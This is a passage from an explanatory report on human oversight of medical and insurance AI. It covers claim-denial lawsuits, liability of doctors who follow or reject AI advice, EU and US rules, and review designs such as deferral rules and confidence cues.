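The two sides also dispute what a broken promise would be worth. The plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for their insurance because they paid for a plan in which clinicians would review claims. UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents courts from reconsidering prices filed with a regulator. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), from August, the plaintiffs reply that the company raised this defence too late. If the overpayment theory succeeds, review by a clinician will have a monetary value even for members who never had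 a claim refused.

### The Cigna case

Cigna, another large insurer, faces a lawsuit over a system called PxDx. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's description of the complaint, the system let Cigna's doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one a second. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs asked a federal court in California on October 30, 2026 to approve a class of 3 million members.

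A doctor cannot open a patient's record in a second, let alone read it. If each of those 3 million people had one refused claim, a single doctor spending one second on each claim could deal with all of them in about 21 working weeks, but at five minutes each, it would take 125 years.

Some refusals don't need a doctor's judgement. If a plan never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, software can apply that rule correctly in a fraction of a second. The insurer should say that a rule decided the claim, so that the patient knows to check the diagnosis code. A doctor's signature would wrongly suggest that somebody had considered the patient's circumstances.

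### Laws that reserve refusals for clinicians

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to refuse, delay or reduce care as not medically necessary. Insurers may use AI, but it must take account of the patient's medical history and may not rely solely on data about groups of patients. A prediction like nH Predict's would therefore not be enough by itself. Several other states have passed similar laws, but state insurance laws generally do not apply to Medicare Advantage, which limits their effect on cases like Lokken's.

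These laws let software approve requests but allow only people to refuse them. This is sensible because a wrong refusal can leave a patient without treatment, which is worse than an insurer losing some money on a wrong approval.

Medicare has adopted a similar division in its WISeR model, which CMS designed to run for six years from January 2026 in six states. Technology companies use AI to review requests for a short list of services that CMS considers prone to waste, and a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse. The list includes keyhole surgery for knee arthritis, which trials have found does little good, so some refusals should spare patients a pointless operation. But CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they avert, which gives them little reason to allow their clinicians time to find grounds for approval. CMS adjusts the payments for quality, which helps only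 if its measures pick up wrongful refusals that nobody appeals.

### Do the reviewers have time to decide?

A law that lets only clinicians issue refusals does not by itself ensure that they read the file. SB 1120 sets no minimum time for a review, and even a minimum would not guarantee a careful one, since a doctor can leave a file open for ten minutes without looking at it. Clinicians who see the AI's recommendation first may also defer to it too readily, a tendency called automation bias, however much time they have.

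Insurers could afford proper reviews. If a clinician spent ten minutes on each of the 3.2 million refusals in Medicare Advantage, the reviews would take about 533,000 hours a year, or the work of roughly 270 full-time clinicians across the industry. At $200 an hour, each review would cost about $33, while refusing the knee replacement in the example would shift at least $8,000 onto the patient.

A regulator could check whether the reviews work by asking independent clinicians to reassess a random sample of unappealed refusals without seeing the insurer's decision. A sample of 400 would give an insurer's rate of wrongful refusals to within about five percentage points, providing a measurement in place of the disputed 90% figure.

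## Who is liable, and what does the law ask of the human reviewer?

Laws that allow only clinicians to issue refusals ensure that a person's name is on the decision. Diagnosis and treatment decisions usually have a doctor's name on them already, and a patient harmed by an AI-assisted decision will probably sue that doctor or the doctor's employer first.

A patient who sues for malpractice generally has to show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. Most of the argument is about breach, which means falling below the standard of care. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, defines this standard as the skill and care that a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty would provide in similar circumstances. English courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion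 would have supported the decision. A wrong decision is therefore not negligent in itself; competent radiologists, for example, miss some cancers.

### Following or rejecting the AI's advice

In 2019, the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen worked out what this standard implies for a doctor who uses AI. In their example, an AI recommends a dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. The doctor can follow or reject the advice, which may be right or wrong. The table shows the likely results under US law, assuming that a doctor who rejects one dose gives the other.

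| The doctor | AI recommended the standard dose | AI recommended a different dose |
|---|---|---|
| Follows correct advice | No injury, no liability | No injury, no liability |
| Follows wrong advice | Injury, but no liability | Injury and liability |
| Rejects correct advice | Injury and liability | Injury, but no liability |
| Rejects wrong advice | No injury, no liability | No injury, no liability |

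Whatever the AI recommended, a doctor is liable only if they depart from the standard dose and the patient is harmed as a result. Ridley reports in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* that Price and his co-authors concluded that the "safest" way to use medical AI is to confirm what the doctor already intended to do.

That is a poor way to use an AI whose recommendations are better than current practice. Suppose an AI recommends a nonstandard dose for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. A doctor who always follows it harms 20 patients and may be liable to all of them, while a doctor who always rejects it harms 80 and is liable to none.

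If following AI became part of the standard of care, two results in the right-hand column would change. The doctor would no longer be liable for following wrong advice, but would be liable for rejecting correct advice. In a passage quoted by HealthExec, Price and his co-authors expected reliance on AI to become a defence well before doctors became liable for rejecting it. US courts usually accept a practice that a respectable minority of doctors still follow, so for some years a doctor might avoid liability with either dose.

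Courts have had little chance to confirm any of this. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor.

### How jurors and medical experts judge the doctor

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested the ovarian cancer example on 2,000 US adults. Each person read one version and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. The dose harmed the patient in every version. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the US and extended it to Germany. The second study included German physicians because German courts rely heavily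 on court-appointed medical experts. The table gives the average ratings.

| Dose given and AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, AI agreed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, AI disagreed | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

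The AI's opinion clearly mattered to the Americans, although under Price and his colleagues' analysis it should not have. In 2020, the AI's agreement with the doctor added about 1.2 points to the rating of either dose, while giving the standard dose added only 0.7. In 2023 the pattern held, but the AI's agreement added only about 0.4 points, a third of the earlier effect. Public attitudes may have changed, or the two survey companies may have recruited different kinds of people.

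Every version of the case ended in harm, so the AI was always wrong when it agreed with the doctor and always right when it disagreed. This means that people were more lenient towards doctors who followed a bad recommendation than towards doctors who rejected a good one. However, the experiments used only one case, and participants did not hear the competing expert witnesses who would appear in a real American trial.

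Michael Bernstein and colleagues found a larger effect for radiologists in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 members of the public judged lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the case. One version did not mention AI, while in the other four an AI had either found or missed the same abnormality. Some participants also learned how often the AI made mistakes.

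In the brain-bleed case, 56% of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50% did, a difference small enough to be chance. When the AI had found the bleed, nearly 75% did. Only a third sided with the patient when the AI had missed the bleed and participants knew how often its "normal" results were wrong.

Error rates are relevant because most disagreements with an AI may be justified. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and an AI flags nine of them along with 50 healthy scans. A radiologist who overrides all 50 false alarms and one correct flag is right in 50 of 51 overrides, but only the missed bleed leads to a lawsuit. Jurors who do not know about the 50 false alarms may think the radiologist ignored an obvious warning.

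How the radiologist worked with the AI also affected jurors' judgments. In a follow-up experiment described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it before the flag. The error and the patient's brain damage were the same in both cases.

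A hospital might adopt double reading to protect itself in court, but that workflow is not necessarily the best for patients. In the studies that Peng Liu and colleagues pooled, teams gained less when clinicians judged the case first. Grayson Baird, who worked on both mock-juror experiments, told Penn State that radiologists have strong incentives not to disagree with AI, and that patients then undergo unnecessary follow-up tests. Fear of a lawsuit therefore adds to automation bias, at least when the AI flags a possible problem.

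### Blame without control

The cultural anthropologist Madeleine Elish described a similar problem outside medicine in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She analysed well-known accidents involving automated systems and argued that people may blame an operator who had limited control over what happened. While a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator, as EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains.

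Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to doctors in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*. In their view, a supervising clinician can draw liability away from the AI's developer as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine. They compare the clinician to a driver using Tesla's Autopilot, which in many collisions handed back control less than a second before impact.

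British law gives patients practical reasons to sue the doctor rather than the developer. A patient who sues the developer has to find and prove a defect in opaque software, which is slow and expensive. Software supplied without hardware may not count as a product. A negligence claim needs less evidence, and the hospital pays because employers are liable for their staff's negligence, but only if the doctor is found to be at fault. The doctor can try to recover some of the money from the developer, whose contract may rule that out.

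Toro-Tobon and colleagues similarly argue that putting a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. A doctor may notice that one recommendation looks wrong, but cannot retrain the system or correct a badly chosen cut-off. If the AI overestimates risk at one hospital, every doctor there has to spot the problem separately, whereas the developer or the hospital could fix it once.

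Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, asked clinicians about this after mock consultations on diabetes treatment and caesarean sections, which used actors as patients and several kinds of simulated AI. The clinicians generally preferred an AI that supplied relevant information, such as the risk of the womb rupturing, without recommending a treatment. There was wide agreement that the clinician would be liable for a bad outcome. One member of the project's patient panel said, "you're always going to be looking to blame a person in the end".

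The white paper recommends that AI tools give clinicians only information until the UK reforms its product liability law. Doctors would then not have to justify rejecting a recommendation, but patients would be worse off if the AI's recommendations are better than the doctors'. A risk score can also influence a decision almost as strongly as a recommendation. If a screen shows a 40% risk for one option and 2% for another, most doctors will infer which one the AI would recommend. The MPS Foundation, which funded the work, focuses on the risks and wellbeing of clinicians as well as on patient safety, so the paper's emphasis on protecting doctors is unsurprising.

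There is a serious argument for keeping a named doctor liable. An injured patient may want compensation, an explanation, and some assurance that the same thing will not happen to anyone else. These are easier to get from a doctor the patient has met, and whose licence a regulator can take away, than from a software company abroad. Patients might also worry that if a hospital, a developer and a regulator share responsibility, each will blame the others.

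But a named doctor is useful to the patient only for what that doctor controls. A patient whose doctor cannot explain the AI's output will get little explanation, and punishing that doctor will not correct the software. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* also points out that when the doctor's employer pays the compensation, developers have no reason to improve their systems beyond what profitability requires, and that lawsuits harm doctors professionally and personally even when somebody else pays.

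Making the hospital liable could still give patients one party to hold to account. Price and Cohen (2024), in *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, propose making hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries within their systems, provided that hospitals can get the information they need about the AI. This has clear advantages over holding the doctor liable, because the hospital buys the AI, can test it on local patients and decides how much time each doctor has to check its output. The doctor would remain responsible for careless work, such as signing a report without opening the scan.

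### The EU AI Act: oversight by design

Malpractice law deals with a reviewer's failure after someone has been hurt. The EU's AI Act sets requirements in advance for high-risk systems, including most AI medical devices. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

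The Act also requires the developer to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, their possible tendency to rely too much on the system. Awareness is probably not enough, since even the trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial missed many errors. A separate article of the Act requires the hospital or other user to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

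Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output. An AI that clears normal mammograms could therefore comply if staff monitored it and could switch it off. The article also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

These duties do not yet apply. An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, delayed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. AI in medical devices must comply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. Stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that triage emergency patients, must comply from December 2, 2027.

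Article 14 may never apply directly to most medical AI. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that the amending law kept medical devices under the high-risk rules. However, Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* reports that a separate proposed reform of EU device law would exempt these devices from the rules unless the European Commission reinstated the requirements.

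The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on that reform on December 3, 2026. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee wants to remove overlapping duties under the AI Act and device law, and have the Commission write rules specifically for AI devices. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. That could shift some of the burden from the developer's design to hospital staff, depending on what the Commission writes.

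Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected to a similar proposal in March, arguing that AI devices would keep the "high-risk" label without meaningful high-risk obligations. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, criticised the December vote, saying that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but fewer checks could still let more faults go unnoticed.

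### The GDPR: meaningful involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions involving health data require suitable safeguards and either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A screening programme that let an AI clear mammograms on its own might need such consent or such a law, although lawyers could argue about whether a normal result counts as a "decision".

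A hospital cannot avoid Article 22 merely by having someone sign off on an automated decision. European data protection authorities say in their guidance that human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The UK's version of the rule, rewritten in 2025, refers expressly to "meaningful human involvement".

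The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated people's credit scores automatically, and banks then decided whether to lend. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. By analogy, an AI's grade for the knee X-ray might count as the decision if the radiologist almost always adopted it. The ruling comes close to a legal test of who holds real authority, but it is uncertain whether a court would apply it to a diagnosis.

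### The FDA: advice that a doctor can check

In the US, a doctor's ability to review an AI's advice can determine whether the FDA regulates the software at all. A 2016 law exempts some decision support from the definition of a medical device. Under the FDA's guidance, which it revised in January 2026, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or certain other signals and patterns.
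2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as the patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or advises a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on them.

Software that grades knee X-rays fails the first condition. A program that reads the knee patient's notes and suggests physiotherapy to the doctor might pass all four if it shows its reasons, but it would fail the third if it advised the patient directly.

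The fourth condition requires the developer to build software that makes review possible, but nobody has to check that the doctor does the review. The FDA's guidance excludes software for urgent decisions because the professional would have too little time to review the reasons. A doctor with 40 routine recommendations to review in a morning may have just as little time for each one.

The FDA also loosened the rules in its January revision, saying it would generally not enforce device requirements against otherwise qualifying software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. A doctor shown only one option may find it harder to think of another. The FDA's later discussion paper on generative AI has not replaced the revised guidance.

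### Suing the developer instead

A new EU law will make it easier to hold developers liable. Directive 2024/2853 covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and explicitly includes software and AI. The patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

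The directive addresses several of the obstacles that Lawton and colleagues describe in Britain:

- **Evidence:** if a patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product is defective.
- **Complexity:** a court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.
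- **Updates:** a developer can be liable for a defect that comes from its own update, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.
- **Contracts:** the developer cannot use its terms of service to escape liability to an injured patient.

The developer also cannot reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the doctor. Suppose a defective AI misses a tumour, a careless radiologist signs the report, and the patient's losses come to €300,000. The patient can claim the full amount from the developer, which may then try to recover part of it from the hospital. This weakens the liability sink, because the radiologist's signature no longer protects the developer.

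Unless a member state decides otherwise, a developer can still argue in its defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Products already on the market stay under the old rules, so the new rules may not cover most of the AI in European hospitals for years. They do not apply in Great Britain. The US has no equivalent statute, and its courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product.

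Even the new directive may not help every patient harmed by an AI's mistake. IDx-DR, for example, is known to miss some cases of diabetic retinopathy. A court may find no defect if the system performs as its developer promised, and the clinic was not negligent if it used the system properly. A patient who loses sight after a missed diagnosis might therefore receive no compensation, as can also happen when a competent doctor misses a disease. Lawton and colleagues discuss a proposal for an insurance pool, funded by clinicians and developers, that could compensate such patients without finding anyone at fault.

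### Developers that accept liability

*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* offers a rule of thumb under which the developer is liable for an autonomous tool, whose results no doctor reviews, if it is used correctly. The clinician is liable for errors made with an assistive tool, on the grounds that clinicians are fully capable of assessing the case independently. The rule for assistive tools is doubtful, because doctors often fail to catch an AI's errors.

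Digital Diagnostics, the company behind IDx-DR, has said it accepts liability for the system's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. The AMA has argued since 2019 that developers of autonomous AI should do both. A company that pays for missed diagnoses has a reason to reduce them, and its insurer has a reason to examine the evidence. But a company can more easily accept liability for a test that looks for one disease in one kind of image than for an AI that handles many drugs and conditions. Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for its system in the Utah pilot, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

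### Present or effective?

A rule can require a human to be present without requiring that person to be any good at catching errors. The table applies this distinction to the main rules.

| Rule | Must a human take part? | Must the human be effective? |
|---|---|---|
| Malpractice law | No, but a doctor who takes part must meet the standard of care | Only as effective as a competent colleague, and a court checks only after an injury |
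| California's law on insurance refusals | Yes, a qualified professional must decide | The reviewer needs qualifications, but there is no minimum review time |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, but generally not in each case | The design must make effective oversight possible |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, for significant decisions, unless an exception applies | Involvement must be meaningful, with authority, competence and attention to the data |
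| FDA decision-support exemption | Yes, a health professional must receive the advice | The software must make review possible |
| EU product liability directive | No | No, because it concerns the safety of the product |

The GDPR and Article 14 of the EU AI Act come closest to requiring an effective reviewer. Neither requires a hospital to measure how many of the AI's errors its doctors catch, or how many correct outputs they wrongly override. A competent radiologist with full authority and plenty of time could satisfy both and still make the AI's results worse.

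## Which designs keep the human decision-maker effective?

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) takes four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. Overseers must be able to change the outcome, know enough to recognise a problem, be in control of their own conduct (which an exhausted doctor may not be), and want to do the job properly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that the clues to an error must be noticeable and reach the overseer in time. It also notes that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.

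For a doctor who reviews an AI's work, these ideas suggest five conditions:

- **An independent view, or information the AI lacks.** A radiologist who looks at the same image with the AI's grade already on the screen has neither. A doctor who has watched the patient climb stairs has both.
- **Time.** The hospital has to schedule enough of it for a proper check, even if that uses up much of what the AI saves.
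- **Competence.** The doctor must be able to do the task without the AI, at least on the cases that need a human.
- **Power to refuse.** The doctor must be able to change or stop the output before it affects the patient.
- **No penalty for refusing.** If an override requires a written justification and acceptance takes one click, the hospital is charging doctors for disagreeing.

Meeting these conditions makes good review possible, but a design is worth adopting only if the extra rescues outweigh any extra wrongful overrides.

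### Whose opinion comes first?

One way to get an independent view is to have the doctor and the AI assess the case separately and then compare answers. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested this with 70 US doctors, almost all in internal medicine. Each doctor had an hour to work on up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4.

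In one group, 27 doctors pasted the case into the AI system and saw its diagnoses before answering. In the other, 43 doctors first answered using conventional resources, then pasted in the case with their answers, and could then revise their answers. In both groups, the system could produce a table showing where the doctor and the AI agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis.

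| Who assessed the case | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctor with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Doctors scored clearly higher with the AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI went first or second. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, as could the differences between either order and the AI alone. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. When the AI went second, doctors' scores on those parts rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

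The trial used the same cases and scoring as the earlier ChatGPT trial, in which doctors gained very little from the chatbot. Everett and colleagues credit the new design for the improvement. That is plausible, but two other differences may also have contributed. Doctors in the new trial pasted in the whole case, so the AI did not depend on their questions for information, and only 8% of them had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. Every group that pasted in the case also got the comparison table, so the trial can't show how much the table helped.

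The AI's opinion was not always independent of the doctor's either. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases. The AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor went first, but in only 3% when the AI went first, despite instructions to the AI to disregard the doctor's answers. A hospital can prevent this influence by running the AI before the doctor answers and hiding the result until the doctor has recorded a view.

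That arrangement need not take much longer. Cases took about ten and a half minutes when the AI went first and one minute more when the doctor did. But the arrangement would provide only the independent view. The doctors in this trial read the same text as the AI, which may be why they did not outperform it. The trial also did not deliberately introduce AI errors, so it is better evidence that an AI can correct doctors than that doctors can correct an AI.

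### Telling the doctor where to look

A doctor with limited time would benefit from knowing which AI outputs are most likely to be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a signal for this purpose after their earlier trial found that trained physicians still missed many errors. They recruited 72 physicians with training in AI to diagnose six written cases. The physicians could consult six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors.

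A randomly chosen group also saw a traffic light and ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which was a reminder that it makes mistakes. According to Lahore University of Management Sciences, which registered the trial, three LLMs (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each rated their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if their average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

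The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the cues made no difference on the three cases with sound advice, the gain on the other three was about 15 points.

Qazi and colleagues call the cues a "nudge", but the traffic light also gave the physicians new information, because two of the three models had not written the recommendation. The physicians may have looked harder at red cases or simply trusted the light. If they trusted the light, the design moved their automation bias from one AI output to another, which would still help patients whenever the light was right.

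Planted errors may also be easier for other models to detect than an AI's natural mistakes, which those models may share. Three models that all overlook the same rare disease would give a high rating to a recommendation that missed it. Before adopting a traffic light, a hospital should therefore test it on errors that its AI has actually made.

### When the AI takes the history and a doctor approves the advice

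Google's g-AMIE, a restricted version of AMIE, may question the patient but may not give individual medical advice. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe how it works:

1. The system interviews the patient by text. A second AI agent screens each message and rewrites any that contains a diagnosis or a recommendation for that patient.
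2. The system drafts a medical note and a message to the patient with a proposed diagnosis and plan.
3. A primary care doctor reads the draft beside the full transcript and edits it.
4. The doctor either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The doctor can do this hours after the interview, so patients can describe their symptoms without waiting for a doctor to be free.

In a simulation, actors performed each of 60 cases three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians, like g-AMIE, were not allowed to give advice. More experienced doctors then reviewed all the drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

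| | g-AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Warning signs asked about | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

Doctors spent about 40% less time reviewing g-AMIE's work than doctors in a previous study spent conducting whole consultations by text. The saving could be quite different when compared with an ordinary visit, in which the doctor talks instead of typing.

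The reviewing doctors' edits improved the diagnostic quality of g-AMIE's drafts in only four of the 60 cases and reduced it in 13. But the doctors were consistently able to correct details that g-AMIE had fabricated or recalled incorrectly, and their edits improved its follow-up plans.

This pattern fits the first of the five conditions. The reviewers could check the facts against a transcript, but for the diagnosis they had no information that g-AMIE lacked. They could not examine the patient, and they had to request another consultation to ask even a quick question. In interviews, they complained that the system gave them too few ways to contact the patient.

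The comparison with clinicians probably makes g-AMIE look better than it should. Few clinicians have taken a history by text while forbidden to discuss what might be wrong, and the researchers didn't train those in the study to do it. The reviewers had no special training either, so practice might make their edits more useful. All the researchers worked for Google's parent company.

A later study tested AMIE without g-AMIE's ban on discussing diagnoses and gave the doctor more information. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 real patients at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. The doctor received the transcript and a summary, and then saw the patient as usual.

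AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases. Raters who did not know the source judged AMIE's and the doctors' diagnoses to be of similar quality, but found the doctors' treatment plans more practical and more cost-effective. The doctors could read AMIE's list first, so their opinions were not independent of AMIE's. The study had no group of patients who saw a doctor without AMIE, and it excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints.

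Another doctor watched each chat live and could stop it if, for example, the patient seemed at risk of harm. None of the 100 chats had to be stopped, but the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as about 4%. Live monitoring uses a doctor's time for the whole conversation, so it suits an early trial much better than routine care.

### Sending only some cases to a doctor

Deferral saves a doctor's attention for the cases where it helps most. The usual rule sets a threshold for the AI's confidence. A better rule also takes into account how well doctors do on the same cases. Let a(s) be the share of cases with confidence score s that the AI gets right, and d(s) the share that doctors get right. The hospital should defer when

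d(s) − a(s) > c

where c is the smallest gain in accuracy that justifies the doctor's time. The table applies this to 1,000 knee X-rays, with invented numbers.

| AI's confidence | X-rays | AI right | Radiologist right | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 686 | 658 | AI |
| Medium | 200 | 160 | 176 | Radiologist |
| Low | 100 | 55 | 80 | Radiologist |

The AI alone would read 901 X-rays correctly and the radiologist alone 914. With deferral, the total is 942, and the radiologist reads only 300 X-rays. The radiologist reads four X-rays for each extra correct result in the low-confidence group, compared with 12.5 in the medium-confidence group. A hospital that is very short of radiologists might therefore set c above 8 percentage points and defer only the low-confidence X-rays.

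CoDoC, which Google researchers published in 2023, is an early medical example of this approach. It uses an AI's confidence score to choose between the AI's reading and a clinician's. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* tested a similar rule for grading liver scarring on CT scans. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most severe scarring, and the AI was better at the early stages. With the combined system, radiologists had 73.7% to 92.0% fewer scans to assess.

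These calculations assume that doctors perform as well on deferred cases as they would without an AI, and they may not. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment in which clinicians treated simulated patients whose acute respiratory failure could have any combination of three causes. The software withheld AI predictions that were likely to mislead and told the clinicians that the AI had abstained. This reduced the harm from bad advice overall, but clinicians left more of the causes untreated.

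*OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites evidence that clinicians who knew a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians with no model, and concludes that having a model defer to clinicians moves errors instead of removing them. This may be because a clinician who sees predictions for two causes and a blank for the third treats the blank as a "no".

If radiologists in the knee example became ten percentage points less accurate on the X-rays that the AI passed to them, they would get 226 of the 300 right instead of 256. The total number correct would fall to 912, slightly worse than with no AI. The hospital could try putting those X-rays on the radiologists' ordinary list without mentioning the AI, but it would need to check that this solved the problem.

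*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested deferral with real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, radiologists alone 91.9%, and radiologists with the AI's help 92.3%. Ordinary deferral, which leaves each case to either the AI or a radiologist alone, got 92.0%, no better than the AI. Adding a third option, sending the case to a radiologist along with the AI's opinion, raised accuracy to 97.5%, with radiologists involved in 38% of decisions.

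The best versions of the three-way rule needed only the type of finding in question, such as a fracture or fluid around the lung, and not the image itself. A hospital could therefore write such a rule as a short list of findings and who should assess each one, and staff could understand and challenge it.

But the dataset was small, and Sun and colleagues merged the opinions of several radiologists into one imaginary reader. They also used existing readings, so no radiologist knew that an AI had handed over the case. The study therefore could not detect the change in behaviour that the respiratory experiment found.

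Whether to rely on the AI or the clinician can also change during a conversation. *DoC* (2026) tested a system that listens to emergency medical dialogues and repeatedly chooses between naming a diagnosis and waiting. After 30% of the dialogue, the system was right in 70.0% of 60 cases and a clinician in 61.7%. By the end, the clinician was right in 90% and the system in 80%. The comparison included only one clinician, so the exact gap means little, but the result suggests using the AI for an early warning and a person for the final diagnosis.

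*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) adds the option of asking for more information, which may be better than passing an incomplete case to a busy doctor. It also points out that there is no clinically validated standard for when a system should defer. A system that defers too often can look safe in a test but delay care and add to doctors' work.

### Making oversight a job worth doing

People may also review an AI's work badly because the job is dull or confusing. Faas and colleagues asked 12 people with experience of marking student work to oversee an AI that had graded 82 answers. They had 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer.

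Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They could not finish, and many felt frustrated, bored or useless. Those who gave themselves a clearer purpose, such as finding students the AI had wrongly failed, had a better experience.

The participants then designed their own screens. All four groups sorted or grouped the answers so that overseers could concentrate on the important ones, and two left out the button for accepting each grade because it encouraged people to mark everything again. Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with research on job satisfaction into 12 recommendations, including making the overseer's role clear, showing the effect of each correction, varying the work, and letting overseers talk to one another. They also warn that giving the AI a human-like personality might make the work more pleasant but increase bias.

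The study did not measure whether any of these screens helped people find more errors, and marking exams is different from reading scans. The participants' first instinct was to do the task again, which produces an independent view but would save a radiologist no time if done for every X-ray. Glancing at every X-ray instead may catch very little. It is probably better to give the radiologist fewer X-rays and enough time to read each one properly, as a good deferral rule does.

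### Counting rescues and wrongful overrides

A hospital can't tell from the design alone whether its reviewers are effective. For each case, its software should record the AI's output, the doctor's first opinion if there was one, the final decision and, once known, the correct answer. The hospital can then count how often doctors corrected the AI's errors and how often they overrode it when it was right.

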